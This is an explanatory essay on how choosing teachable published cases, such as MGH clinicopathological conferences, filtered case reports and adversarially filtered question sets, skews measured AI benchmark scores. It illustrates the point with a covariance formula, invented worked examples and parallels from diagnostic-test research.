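# How choosing instructive published cases affects measured AI capability

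## What teachable cases are and why AI is tested on them

Researchers often test AI systems on cases published for their teaching value. In medicine, the standard source is the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, a series of case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (at first under an earlier name) has printed since 1923. Each Case Record presents one real patient's history, examination and early test results. An expert reasons through them, and then a pathologist or radiologist gives the diagnosis. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used 300 of these cases to test AI-written second opinions. The median case description was 1,036 words long.

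An ordinary emergency-department chart often ends without a diagnosis that explains the patient's symptom. Wen, Espinola and colleagues (2015), in *Do Emergency Department Patients Receive a Pathological Diagnosis?*, used a national survey of US hospital visits to study adults who arrived with chest pain, abdominal pain or headache and then went home. In 2009, 37% of them left without an explanatory diagnosis, as did 48% of those with chest pain. The physician had in effect restated the complaint, writing "chest discomfort" rather than a cause such as gastritis. This is partly because physicians are reluctant to commit to a diagnosis, for legal and other reasons. Some emergency physicians also believe their job is to rule out whatever could kill the patient and leave the rest to someone else.

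Those figures are old, and they cover only people who went home. Admitted patients more often have a specific diagnosis, but not always. In *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department* (2022), 14.6% of 686 patients were admitted to an internal medicine ward with an unspecific diagnosis. The complaint recorded on arrival can also be vague or missing. *Chief Complaints, Underlying Diagnoses, and Mortality in Adult, Non-trauma Emergency Department Visits* covers 223,612 visits in southern Denmark between 2016 and 2018. The largest group of complaints was "non-specific symptoms", at 19.3%, and the complaint was missing from the register for another 12.9% of visits.

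How much we can learn about patients like these from a good score on Case Records depends on how the cases were chosen. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare systems. The *target population* is all the inputs a system would receive in the use that a claim is about. If the claim is that a model can help emergency physicians, the target population is everyone who comes to the emergency department, including the people who go home with "chest discomfort". The *selection rule* is the criteria, written or unwritten, for choosing which cases from the target population enter the benchmark. A *teachable case* is one that somebody published, designed or kept because it is instructive, has a known answer and can be told as a complete story.

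Selection rules often go unwritten, but Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) stated theirs in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which presents a benchmark that imitates the oral examination of medical students. They picked cases for clinical relevance, diagnostic complexity and educational value. They prioritized common presentations, problems that call for several kinds of information, conditions that are dangerous to miss, and cases that "follow clear diagnostic pathways". The last criterion would exclude a patient whose work-up went on for a month without clear direction and then stopped. Their software produced 1,952 structured cases from published case reports, of which 990 remained after human review. Where a report left something implicit or incomplete, clinicians filled it in from standard medical knowledge.

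### How a patient becomes a Case Record

A *clinicopathological conference*, or CPC, is a teaching session in which an expert reasons through a difficult case before hearing the answer. According to Proto (2022), the hospital's magazine, the Harvard medical student Walter Cannon was sitting through four hours of lectures a day in 1898 and envied a roommate at the law school, who was learning from real cases. Cannon urged the method on the physician Richard Cabot, who adopted it. From 1910, Cabot and the pathologist James Wright presented the cases of patients who had died. The Russell Museum (2025), the hospital's museum of medical history, describes the Thursday sessions, in which an expert went through the patient's history, took questions about method and offered a diagnosis. Everyone could then compare the diagnosis with the autopsy, which was the only way to be certain at the time. Cabot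 began mailing the cases to about 800 subscribers in 1915, and the journal took them over in 1923.

From the start, therefore, the cases had known answers and were chosen for what they teach. By 2002, when Nancy Lee Harris became editor, many of the conferences were about "zebras", rare conditions that few physicians will ever see. Harris added complex diseases whose treatment was the lesson. In 2022 the editor, Eric Rosenberg, and five deputies were meeting once a week to choose a case. Rosenberg told Proto that every case "has to provide a fundamentally significant educational opportunity". The hospital's doctors suggested some cases without being asked, and sometimes Rosenberg went looking for a topic, such as the first patient admitted with H1N1 influenza in 2009.

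At least one case has been published without a diagnosis. The hematologist David Sykes presented a patient with too many red blood cells, kidney failure and other findings that did not fit together, and asked readers to get in touch if they had seen anything similar. Doctors at two other centers answered almost at once. The illness turned out to be new and is now called TEMPI syndrome. Proto treats the episode as a rarity, and the case would have been useless as a test item when it appeared because there was no diagnosis to mark an answer against.

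Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* that the discussant at the conference hears a prepared account of the patient and has usually had no part in the care. The discussant works through a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the findings, and then commits to one of them and to the test that would confirm it. The pathologist or radiologist speaks last, and the journal prints a lightly edited transcript. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, describe the published cases as "diagnostic puzzles" that end in a definitive answer confirmed by pathology.

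Readers from outside medicine have noticed that these cases are deliberately written as puzzles. In *Structure and Meaning in the “Cabot Cases”*, Mattern compared 100 recent Case Records with the case histories of the ancient physician Galen. Mattern found rich portraits of patients, some idealized types of patient, and a heroic hospital that rescues people from the incompetence of other hospitals. These features don't make the medical facts wrong, but they do mean that, unlike a triage note, the account was shaped with a reader in mind.

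Massachusetts General Hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records* quotes Benjamin Castleman, who co-edited a collection of the conferences in 1960, as saying that it is "less important to pinpoint the correct diagnosis" than to give a logical and instructive analysis. Castleman did not mind the discussant getting the answer wrong if it was almost unattainable. AI evaluations have mostly scored the diagnosis rather than the analysis, because the diagnosis is the part that can be marked.

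Evaluators then select among the published cases. McDuff and colleagues started with 326 case texts and dropped 23 that were about managing a patient rather than diagnosing one. Buckley and colleagues used the 377 of 409 recent conferences that had a section headed "Differential Diagnosis". *AI Consilium* uses 300 of an original 310 cases; the other ten had no definitive diagnosis or were too long for the model that an earlier team was testing. These exclusions are small, and most of them favor cases that pose a diagnostic question and answer it.

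### Why diagnostic computers got the same cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) credits a 1959 *Science* article by Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted with making complex cases the standard for judging diagnostic machines in medicine. Ledley and Lusted set out to describe how physicians reason in terms of symbolic logic, probability and value theory. If diagnosis has that structure, a computer might be able to do it, and a hard case with a settled answer is an obvious test. Every kind of diagnostic program since then, from early probability calculators through hand-written rule systems to online symptom checkers, has been tested on cases from the *New England Journal* conferences.

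The limits of early computers probably contributed to the use of published cases. *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, a later commentary on the article, reports that computers then could only process a job as one batch. They could not run a program that asked a question, waited for the reply and decided what to ask next, so early researchers aimed at a correct diagnosis from everything in the medical record at once. Printed case conferences suited this approach well because they provided all the evidence before the reasoning started. The researchers recognized that this differed from clinical practice. In a companion paper of the same year, *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis*, Ledley and Lusted (1959) wrote that much work remained in trying the methods "under practical conditions".

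The first systematic trial of INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program from the University of Pittsburgh, used clinicopathological conferences (CPCs). *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) explains that CPCs were chosen because the cases were hard and held enough detail for a computer to work on. Of 42 conferences from 1969, the researchers kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the program's knowledge base, since it could not name a disease it had no entry for. They could then compare the program with two groups of doctors whose opinions were already available. INTERNIST-1 got 25 of the 43 major diagnoses right, the hospital's own clinicians 28 and the conference discussants 35, counting a correct leading candidate as right.

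### Hacking challenges, contest problems and curated bugs

Other fields developed similar material in their own ways. Computer security has the *capture-the-flag* (CTF) challenge, in which somebody builds a deliberately vulnerable system and hides a string of text, the flag, inside it, and solvers break in to retrieve it. Mathematics and programming have competition problems, which a committee writes so that a strong contestant can solve them in the time allowed. Software engineering has the curated bug, a fault that researchers take from the history of a real program, along with the developers' repair and usually a test that fails before the repair and passes after it.

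Evaluators use all of these mostly because they are convenient, and above all because their answers can be checked. A script can compare a flag with the hidden string, or run a test on repaired code, thousands of times with almost no effort. Medical answers are harder to check than the phrase "known answer" suggests, because someone still has to judge whether a proposed disease is close enough to the real one. In a study by Brodeur and colleagues, two physicians who rated the same AI-written differentials agreed on 120 of 143. Buckley and colleagues used a language model to do the marking, and it matched physicians' verdicts 86% of the time. Marking these cases is therefore workable, and far easier than marking an emergency visit for which nobody ever established what was wrong.

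The cases are also self-contained. A CPC comes as a page of text, and a CTF challenge or a curated bug comes as a package that runs on the evaluator's own machine. Every system tested therefore gets the same input, and evaluators don't have to recruit patients or run an experimental model on a company's network. Because the cases are published, other researchers can repeat the test, which is why Chiu and colleagues used only public repositories. But published cases or their answers may also be in a model's training data, a problem called *contamination*.

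Teachable cases also often come with a human result to compare the AI against. Contests have rankings, capture-the-flag (CTF) events have scoreboards, curated bugs have their developers' fixes, and clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) have the discussant's diagnosis. For routine work, an evaluator usually has to pay for a human baseline.

### What the selection favors

A case is likely to be selected and published for teaching if it has a known answer, tells a complete story and is difficult in a way that teaches something. Routine inputs can have any of these properties, but few have all three.

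The CPCs are hard to diagnose. Buckley and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 20 internal-medicine physicians, free to search the internet, worked on 302 of them. The physicians put the right diagnosis first in 24% of cases and in their top ten in 45%. The cases also cover a wide range of disease, with 4,009 different diagnoses in 7,102 conferences. Arjun Manrai, the senior researcher on Buckley's project, told Caruso in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case* that the cases are "filled with distractions and red herrings". A complete story can therefore still contain misleading facts, but in a CPC a presenter has left them in an account that also contains what the solver needs, which a real chart may not.

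A score on teachable cases may overstate or understate how well the same system would do on routine ones. Known answers should raise the score because the test excludes patients nobody could diagnose. Complete case histories should also raise it, because someone has already collected and ordered the facts. Instructive difficulty may lower it, since a model that fails to recognize a disease most doctors never see could still be reliable on pneumonia, which is far more common in emergency departments.

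People who build tests from these cases have long warned against reading too much into the results. Miller and colleagues wrote in 1982 that CPCs should not be used to validate a program for clinical use. Bokov and colleagues wrote in 2026 that results on their benchmark "should not be interpreted as performance in routine practice", because Case Records favor unusual and difficult patients. That alone would, if anything, make the scores too low for routine practice. Buckley and colleagues call the cases "highly-curated and information-dense" and worry that careless use of them overstates what AI can do in real diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues likewise suspect that models score higher because clinicians have cleaned up the cases. Both effects can occur in the same case, and it is unclear from these warnings which is larger.

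## How selection moves a score, and in which direction

Including hard diagnoses in a case collection lowers a system's score, while leaving out the missing patients raises it. We can work out which effect is larger if we know, for every case in the target population, how likely the system is to get it right and how likely the case is to enter the benchmark. Survey statisticians already have the formula for this, because the people who answer a questionnaire are also a selected group.

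### A formula for the difference

Let a be the chance that a system gets a particular case right, and s the chance that the selection rule picks that case. Both vary from case to case. If E is the average over the whole target population, then E(a) is the population mean, the score the system would get if tested on every case, and E(s) is the share of the population that ends up in the benchmark.

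A case adds a correct answer to the benchmark only if the rule picks it and the system then gets it right, which happens with probability a × s. The benchmark mean is the number of correct answers divided by the number of cases picked, or E(as) / E(s). Subtracting the population mean gives

benchmark mean − population mean = E(as) / E(s) − E(a) = [E(as) − E(a)E(s)] / E(s) = **Cov(a, s) / E(s)**

The expression in square brackets is the definition of the covariance of a and s. It is positive if the cases with the best chance of selection tend to be ones the system handles well, and negative if they tend to be ones it handles badly. Dividing by E(s) takes out the size of the benchmark: if we halve every s, the covariance halves too and the difference stays the same. (Any actual benchmark is one draw from this process, so its score will scatter around the benchmark mean.)

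The formula does not determine the sign. Dropping illegible charts favors cases with high a, while preferring rare diseases probably favors cases with low a, and many real rules do both. Because a depends on the system as well as the case, the same rule can raise one system's score and lower another's.

Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit the survey version of the formula to a 1988 paper by Bethlehem. They tested it on people whose true answers they could look up. In the Swedish town of Solna, 41% of the people sampled returned the questionnaire. According to tax records, their average income was about 383,000 kronor, against 352,000 for the whole sample. In a university psychology department only 28% replied, yet the average salaries of respondents and nonrespondents differed by less than 100 kronor. The department had just 82 members, so the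 small difference could be luck, but it shows that a small selected share doesn't have to give a wrong average, because the error depends on whether selection and outcome are related.

Even when that relation is very weak, it can make a large sample much less accurate than its size suggests. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) gives Xiao-Li Meng's version of the earlier formula for a sample already drawn, with the covariance written as a correlation times two standard deviations. The error of the sample average is exactly ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ, where f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome. If f is 1% and ρ is 0.005, a huge sample estimates the average about as accurately as 400 random draws. *Six Statistical Senses*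 (2022) applies this to polling, where answers from 2.3 million potential US voters would estimate Donald Trump's vote share no better than a random sample of about 400 who respond fully and truthfully. Nobody can calculate ρ from the selected sample alone, because it depends on the missing outcomes.

Collecting more data doesn't remove the error that selection causes. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) used conversations in which people had rated every response from a language model, so the true average could be calculated. They then drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, and treated these samples as random. As the samples grew, the error persisted and the confidence intervals narrowed around a wrong value. Intervals that should have contained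 the true average 95% of the time did so much less often.

Few AI benchmarks select their items at random. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items, and 7.0% used it for all of them. Another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets. One of their examples is the AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score is therefore weak evidence of ability on the same kind of problem with awkward numbers.

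### A worked example with 1,000 patients

Suppose that 1,000 patients come to a hospital, and an editor picks some of them for a teaching collection. The numbers here are invented.

| Cases | Number | a | s | Expected in benchmark | Expected correct there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, well documented | 500 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Ordinary, messy records | 350 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare, confirmed | 50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 30 | 19.5 |
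| Never resolved | 100 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For patients whose illness nobody explained, *a* is the chance that the system names the disease they really had, even though no one could confirm it.

The system gets 28 of the benchmark's 40 cases right, or 70%. Over the whole population it gets 425 + 192.5 + 32.5 + 10 = 660 right, or 66%, so the benchmark overstates the system's accuracy by four percentage points. The formula gives the same result. E(as) is 0.028 and E(a)E(s) is 0.66 × 0.04 = 0.0264, so the covariance is 0.0016, and dividing by E(s) = 0.04 gives 0.04. In Meng's version, the corresponding correlation is about 0.017.

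The four-point difference is the net result of two large distortions in opposite directions. If the editor had only removed the messy and unresolved cases, the score would have been 83.2%, which is 17 points too high. Filling three-quarters of the collection with rare diseases then lowers the score by 13 points.

Suppose the system is worse at rare diseases, with a = 0.50 instead of 0.65, and everything else stays the same. The benchmark mean falls to (8.5 + 15) / 40 = 58.75%. The population mean barely moves, to 65.25%, because only 50 patients in 1,000 have a rare disease. With the same editor and selection rule, the benchmark now understates the population mean by 6.5 points.

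The benchmark and hospital means are equal when a for rare diseases is about 0.59. Someone who compared them at that point would conclude that the benchmark was representative, and would be wrong about the next model. If developers mostly improve their models on rare diseases, a collection like this one will go from understating the models' capability to overstating it.

A larger collection from the same editor would make the wrong result look more certain without correcting it. With 40 cases, chance alone moves the score by about seven points either way, which would hide a four-point difference. With 4,000 cases from 100,000 similar patients, chance moves the score by less than one point, but the four-point difference remains.

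### Comparisons between systems, and with people

A skewed benchmark can give the right gap between two systems even if both scores are wrong, provided one system is worse by the same amount on every kind of case. A system that scored ten points lower than the first one in every row of the table would be ten points behind both on the benchmark and in the hospital.

In general, we have to apply the formula to the gap itself. If d is the difference between two systems' chances of getting a case right, the benchmark gap minus the population gap is Cov(d, s) / E(s). This error in the gap can be large even if the error in each score is modest, and it can be zero even if both scores have large errors. Here are the two systems from the example, along with a third that is better at messy records (0.70) but has only 0.55 on rare diseases, and a group of doctors with 0.65 and 0.30 respectively. All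 four do equally well on the other cases.

| | Benchmark | Population |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% | 66% |
| System B | 58.75% | 65.25% |
| System C | 62.5% | 70.75% |
| Doctors | 43.75% | 67.75% |

A leads B by more than 11 points on the benchmark but by less than one point in the hospital. A also beats C on the benchmark, although C is the better system for this hospital. A beats the doctors by 26 points on the benchmark but does slightly worse than they do on the patients who come in. I deliberately made the doctors bad at rare diseases, but that assumption isn't strange given how poorly physicians did on real conference cases.

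Task selection can substantially change the measured gap between systems on real benchmarks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares the Eligibility Module, a program for applying legal rules, with general language models on tasks from LegalBench. On tasks the researchers picked because the rules have several parts, the program beat Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by up to 41 percentage points. The researchers then drew six more tasks at random, committing to the draw before reading the task descriptions, and the program won by only 1 to 3 points. Most of the random tasks involved sorting single clauses into categories, so the large margin may well be real for complicated rules, but it doesn't apply to legal tasks in general.

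Testing models only on well-formed questions can also hide differences between them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that four models scored between 88% and 96% on such questions about recent news. When the researchers added a false detail to each question, such as a wrong name or date, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 8 points to 51, with Grok 4 at 70% and GPT-5 at 19%. The order of the models stayed broadly the same. Real users don't put a false detail in every question, so the gap in ordinary use is probably between 8 and 51 points.

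Some benchmark builders select questions by whether models answer them correctly. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, contributors could submit a question for human review only if several leading models had failed it (for multiple choice, if the models did worse on average than guessing). About 13,000 questions passed this check, after more than 70,000 logged attempts. This rule deliberately lowers the covariance between selection and correct answers, at least for the models used in the filtering. A low score on the benchmark therefore doesn't estimate how often models fail on expert questions in general.

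This kind of filtering can also be unfair between models. The experiments in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) removed questions that were easy for a filtering model. Stronger filtering models lowered the scores of every model tested, and the drop could be disproportionately large for a model built on the same pretrained base as the filter. Something similar may have happened with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, whose creators discarded candidate questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that later GPT-3 models did much better on the questions that had not been filtered this way. The comparison is imperfect because the creators wrote the unfiltered questions afterwards, using the filtered ones as inspiration.

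Selection can set the human baseline too. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a collection of abstract reasoning puzzles, includes only tasks that at least two human testers solved, so "100% of tasks are solvable by humans" follows from the rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses interactive environments and similarly requires that at least two of ten people finish every level. An environment that eight of the ten failed could still be included, although six or more people solved many of the environments. *ARCANA* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, gives the human result both ways. At least two people solved 96% of its 200 tasks, but the average person got 69% right. It kept the eight tasks that failed the two-person threshold. A model that scored 80% would be behind humans by the first measure and ahead by the second.

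### How medicine met the problem with diagnostic tests

Doctors ran into the same difficulty decades ago with blood tests and scans. They describe such a test by its *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease who test negative. Both measures can change with the mix of people tested, which is called the *spectrum effect*. In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out that a study could misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it included too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that tests make most of their mistakes on people close to the cut-off between healthy and ill, so accuracy depends on how many such people are in the study. A pregnancy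 test would look more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where almost everyone is either clearly pregnant or clearly not, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) explain in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that a study will usually overestimate sensitivity if it takes its patients from the "sickest of the sick", and specificity if it takes its controls from the "wellest of the well". Their example is a blood test for acute heart failure in emergency department patients who are short of breath. Of the 842 patients who did not have acute heart failure, 72 had a chronically weak heart but were breathless for another reason, such as bronchitis, and their test results were misleadingly high. The test's specificity was 76% with these patients included and would have been about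 82% without them.

Kohn and colleagues also compare three studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Two of them enrolled patients when it was convenient, 146 in total, and found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The third, with 183 patients, used a *consecutive sample*, meaning it enrolled every eligible patient in order of arrival, and it required the operator to give a verdict even when the scan was ambiguous. It found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Kohn and colleagues suspect that the first two studies left out the ambiguous scans, though they can't confirm it.

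Researchers have measured the average size of the effect with the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which combines sensitivity and specificity into one number. If a test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the odds of a positive result are 80 to 20, or 4, among people with the disease and 20 to 80, or 0.25, among people without it. Its diagnostic odds ratio is 4 / 0.25 = 16. A useless test would have a ratio of 1. A *relative* diagnostic odds ratio compares studies that have some design feature with studies that don't. If it is 3.0 for a design flaw, a test that would get 16 in a well-designed study gets 48 in studies with the flaw.

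In 1999 Lijmer and colleagues published such a comparison for 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. Studies that recruited diseased people and a separate control group had a relative odds ratio of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If sensitivity and specificity share the gain equally, tripling the odds ratio would make our 80% test appear to have only about 87% for each, which is still a serious error when a doctor has to decide whom to treat.

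Rutjes and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the exercise with 487 studies. The last column shows how each ratio would change the 80% test, again assuming equal shares.

| Design feature | Relative odds ratio | 95% interval | An 80% test would appear as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients not consecutive | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.1 | 83% |
| Severe cases with healthy controls | 4.9 | 0.6 to 37.3 | 90% |
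| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 74% |

I would not rely on the figure of 4.9, because only five studies had that design and the interval is wide. At the low end, the test looks slightly worse than it is (76%), and at the high end it looks nearly perfect (96%). The 3.0 from Lijmer and colleagues is much better supported, though it covers a broader group of designs.

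The last row matters most here because selection made the tests in it look worse. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that doctors may not send obvious cases for the test, which leaves the doubtful ones. They also say that selection can bias nonconsecutive studies in either direction. Researchers will overestimate accuracy if they leave out complicated patients and underestimate it if they leave out clear-cut ones, for example because confirming the disease takes an expensive or invasive procedure.

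Sometimes the design makes little visible difference. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pools studies of a rapid genetic test, several of which enrolled controls not suspected of having the disease. When the researchers dropped the four studies with the most obvious control groups, the overall results hardly changed. But only five studies remained, with sensitivities from 59% to 92%, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

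### An effect to report, or a bias?

Some epidemiologists object to the older name for this effect, "spectrum bias". Mulherin and Miller proposed "spectrum effect" in 2002, and Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer it. They reason that a test's performance really does differ between groups, so the mistake is in applying one group's result to another, not in measuring one group correctly.

Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary family doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection. One study compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. If about 10% of the doctor's own patients with a cold or sore throat have a bacterial infection, then by those figures a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of having one. A second study, in the general population, found 72%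 sensitivity and 92% specificity, which lowers the chance to 50%. Both studies may be accurate, but only the second included the kind of patient the doctor sees.

I think this reply is right, and it applies to AI benchmarks too. A score of 70% on our 40 invented cases correctly describes performance on those cases. *SQBench* (2026), a set of 220 workplace tasks for AI agents, takes the same position. It states that its tasks are not a statistically representative sample of organizations' work, and that readers should interpret the industry results only as performance within the task set. In the formula, this makes the benchmark its own target population, so every s is 1 and the difference is zero. But a company that wants to know whether an agent can do its paperwork has a different target population, so the company has to account for the covariance on its own.

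Mulherin and Miller advise reporting results separately for each kind of patient. In our example, this would mean publishing 85% for ordinary well-documented cases and 65% for rare ones, instead of 70% for everything. A hospital could then combine the two figures in proportion to its own mix of these cases. But it would have no figure for the 450 patients with messy records or no diagnosis, and reweighting cannot supply one, because those patients had no chance of selection.

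A biased study can still be informative if we know the direction of the bias. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of whether plain X-rays can detect a blocked shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The study's design was bound to exaggerate the test's sensitivity, which still came out too low, so doctors could safely conclude that a normal X-ray doesn't rule out a blockage. We could reason the same way about an AI system that does badly on a benchmark made only of easy, tidy cases. This reasoning is harder to apply to case conferences, because their cases are both tidy and difficult, and we don't know in advance whether they raise or lower the score.

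### Where the comparison with diagnostic tests breaks down

The medical studies are good evidence that case selection can meaningfully distort measured accuracy in either direction, but they don't show how much it distorts an AI system's score on open-ended tasks. Kohn and colleagues assume that a disease is either present or absent, and they set aside tests whose results fall into more than two unordered categories. A differential diagnosis is an extreme case of such a test, with thousands of possible answers. Every patient in a collection of case conferences is ill, so without healthy controls we can't calculate specificity or turn a relative odds ratio of 3.0 into a prediction about top-1 accuracy.

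Selecting published cases may not raise an AI's score the way selecting severe cases raises a blood test's measured accuracy. The blood test does well on severe disease because the patients' levels are far from the cut-off. Editors of case conferences often want harder cases, in which an expert could plausibly mistake the illness for something else.

Teachable cases also differ from blood samples in that somebody has usually rewritten them, which may make them easier than the original charts. The formula leaves this out because it assumes *a* is the same inside and outside the benchmark. If editing raises the chance of a correct answer by five points on average for the selected cases, we have to add five points to the covariance term, and the 70% in our example becomes 75% even though the editor picked the same patients.

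The target population is also often unclear. A clinic can list the patients who came in last month, but nobody has a list of all legal questions or all reasoning tasks. E(a) has no definite value until someone specifies which questions or tasks the population includes.

Finally, a depends on what counts as a right answer. In our example, the system got 10% on the patients whose illness nobody explained, because we asked it to name the disease. We could instead score whether it recognized that the cause was uncertain and suggested a sensible next step. If it did that for 70 of those 100 patients, its population mean would rise from 66% to 72%, and the benchmark score, still 70%, would be too low rather than too high.

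## Cases kept because someone found the answer

The benchmark included none of the 100 patients in the invented hospital whose illness went unexplained. The *solvability filter* is the part of a selection rule that drops cases without an established answer. Nearly every diagnostic benchmark has one, often unintentionally.

The filter works in stages. Doctors investigate a patient and either confirm a diagnosis or stop looking. If they stop, there is usually no case report, because the story has no ending, and a benchmark builder who finds the record anyway has nothing to put in the answer column. The builder then calculates accuracy over the cases that are left. Suppose that q is the share of solved cases in the target population, a₁ is a system's accuracy on them, and a₀ is its accuracy on the rest. Then

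population mean = q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₀

A benchmark of solved cases can at best estimate a₁. Since a₀ could be anything from 0 to 1, the population mean could be anything from q × a₁ to q × a₁ + (1 − q). In 2009, 37% of US emergency patients who went home had no explanatory diagnosis, so the range for all those who went home would be 37 percentage points wide.

In *aiDIVA*, Boceck, Laugwitz and colleagues (2026) present a program that ranks a patient's genetic variants by how likely each is to have caused the disease. Their institute in Tübingen had sequenced 21,763 patients with rare diseases by June 2023 and had reached a firm genetic diagnosis for 4,186 of them, or 19%. The benchmark kept 3,041 of these, leaving out diseases caused by types of variant the program doesn't handle. On the third of the benchmark held back from training, aiDIVA placed the causal variant among its top three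 in 97.4% of cases. But the benchmark covers only 14% of the patients sequenced, so from that score alone, the success rate over all patients could be anywhere from 14% to nearly 100%. Some of the other patients may have no genetic disease to find, and it isn't clear what success would mean for them.

The filter also hides how a system behaves when there is no answer to give. A benchmark of solved cases can't distinguish a system that would tell the doctor it can't explain the findings from one that would name a plausible disease and prompt a pointless biopsy. Boceck and colleagues report, without giving a rate, that language models often fail to recognize that a case is unsolvable with current knowledge, and that the models' answers for undiagnosed patients were unreliable.

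### From 75,434 case reports to 1,050

Benchmark builders seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to follow the filtering. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) do give that detail in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* for MedEVM, their September 2026 diagnostic benchmark built from published case reports.

| Stage | Cases left |
|---|---|
| Case reports collected | 75,434 |
| Sorted into history, examination, tests and final diagnosis | 52,147 |
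| Complete enough to use | 36,020 |
| Turned into a usable ten-option question | 7,472 |
| Passed checks on when the answer becomes clear | 1,810 |
| Sampled for the benchmark | 1,050 |

The completeness check removed 16,127 reports. Of these, 8,130 lacked evidence from one of the three stages of a work-up (presentation, basic tests and advanced confirmation), 6,378 had too little history, and 1,437 had fewer than two informative tests. Another 94 had no text about tests, and 88 didn't mention a complaint or symptoms.

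These five counts add up to exactly 16,127, and none of them is for reports that lacked a single final diagnosis, though the check required one. Unsolved cases had evidently been filtered out earlier. Some may have been dropped in the sorting step, which removed 23,287 reports with no published breakdown, but most were probably excluded years before, when doctors decided which patients to write up. Someone who looked only at the reasons for exclusion would see a screen for thorough records and miss this larger selection for solved cases.

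The later steps removed ambiguous cases. Feng and colleagues excluded reports with compound diagnoses or several defensible answers, because the complete evidence had to support exactly one of the ten options. Three AI models then had to agree on which finding made the correct diagnosis certain. These steps favor cases on which a system should do well. But the researchers also excluded questions that strong models could answer from superficial cues, which should lower scores. The final benchmark is 1.4% of the original pool, and nobody knows whether models would score higher or lower on the rest.

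### Patients who arrived without a diagnosis

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research program, seems to offer a way around the filter. According to its *Information for health care providers* (2025), participants must have a condition that doctors have failed to diagnose after a thorough evaluation. Two groups have tested AI on its patients, with very different results.

Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, gave GPT-4o the intake summaries of 90 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They scored its lists of possible diagnoses on the Bond scale, on which 5 means that the list includes the exact final diagnosis. GPT-4o scored 5 for 12 patients (13.3%). For nine more, it named the right condition but not the right genetic subtype. The network's physicians had identified the diagnosis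 by clinical review for five patients (5.6%). GPT-4o's lead of seven patients is encouraging but modest. The published significance test treats the physicians' 5.6% as fixed, although it also comes from a small count.

All 90 patients had a diagnosis by April 2024, so the researchers could mark the answers. The patients were undiagnosed when they arrived but had passed the solvability filter by the time of the study, after a median search of 7.6 years. The network eventually solved all these cases, so the 5.6% isn't its success rate either. Neither percentage includes patients whom Vanderbilt never diagnosed.

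In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), Buckley, Conci and colleagues report a far higher figure for Dr. CaBot, a system they built to imitate the discussants at case conferences. From referral letters alone, it identified the "working diagnosis" of 50 of 72 patients (69%).

Two genetic counselors cut the original 84 letters to 72, removing those that were too short to be informative or had no correct diagnosis available. The methods section doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 84 from the network's applications. Only 26 of the 72 patients had received a diagnosis through the network's evaluation. For the other 46, specialists had read the records and suggested a diagnosis, so CaBot's answer counted as "correct" if it agreed with their leading hypothesis.

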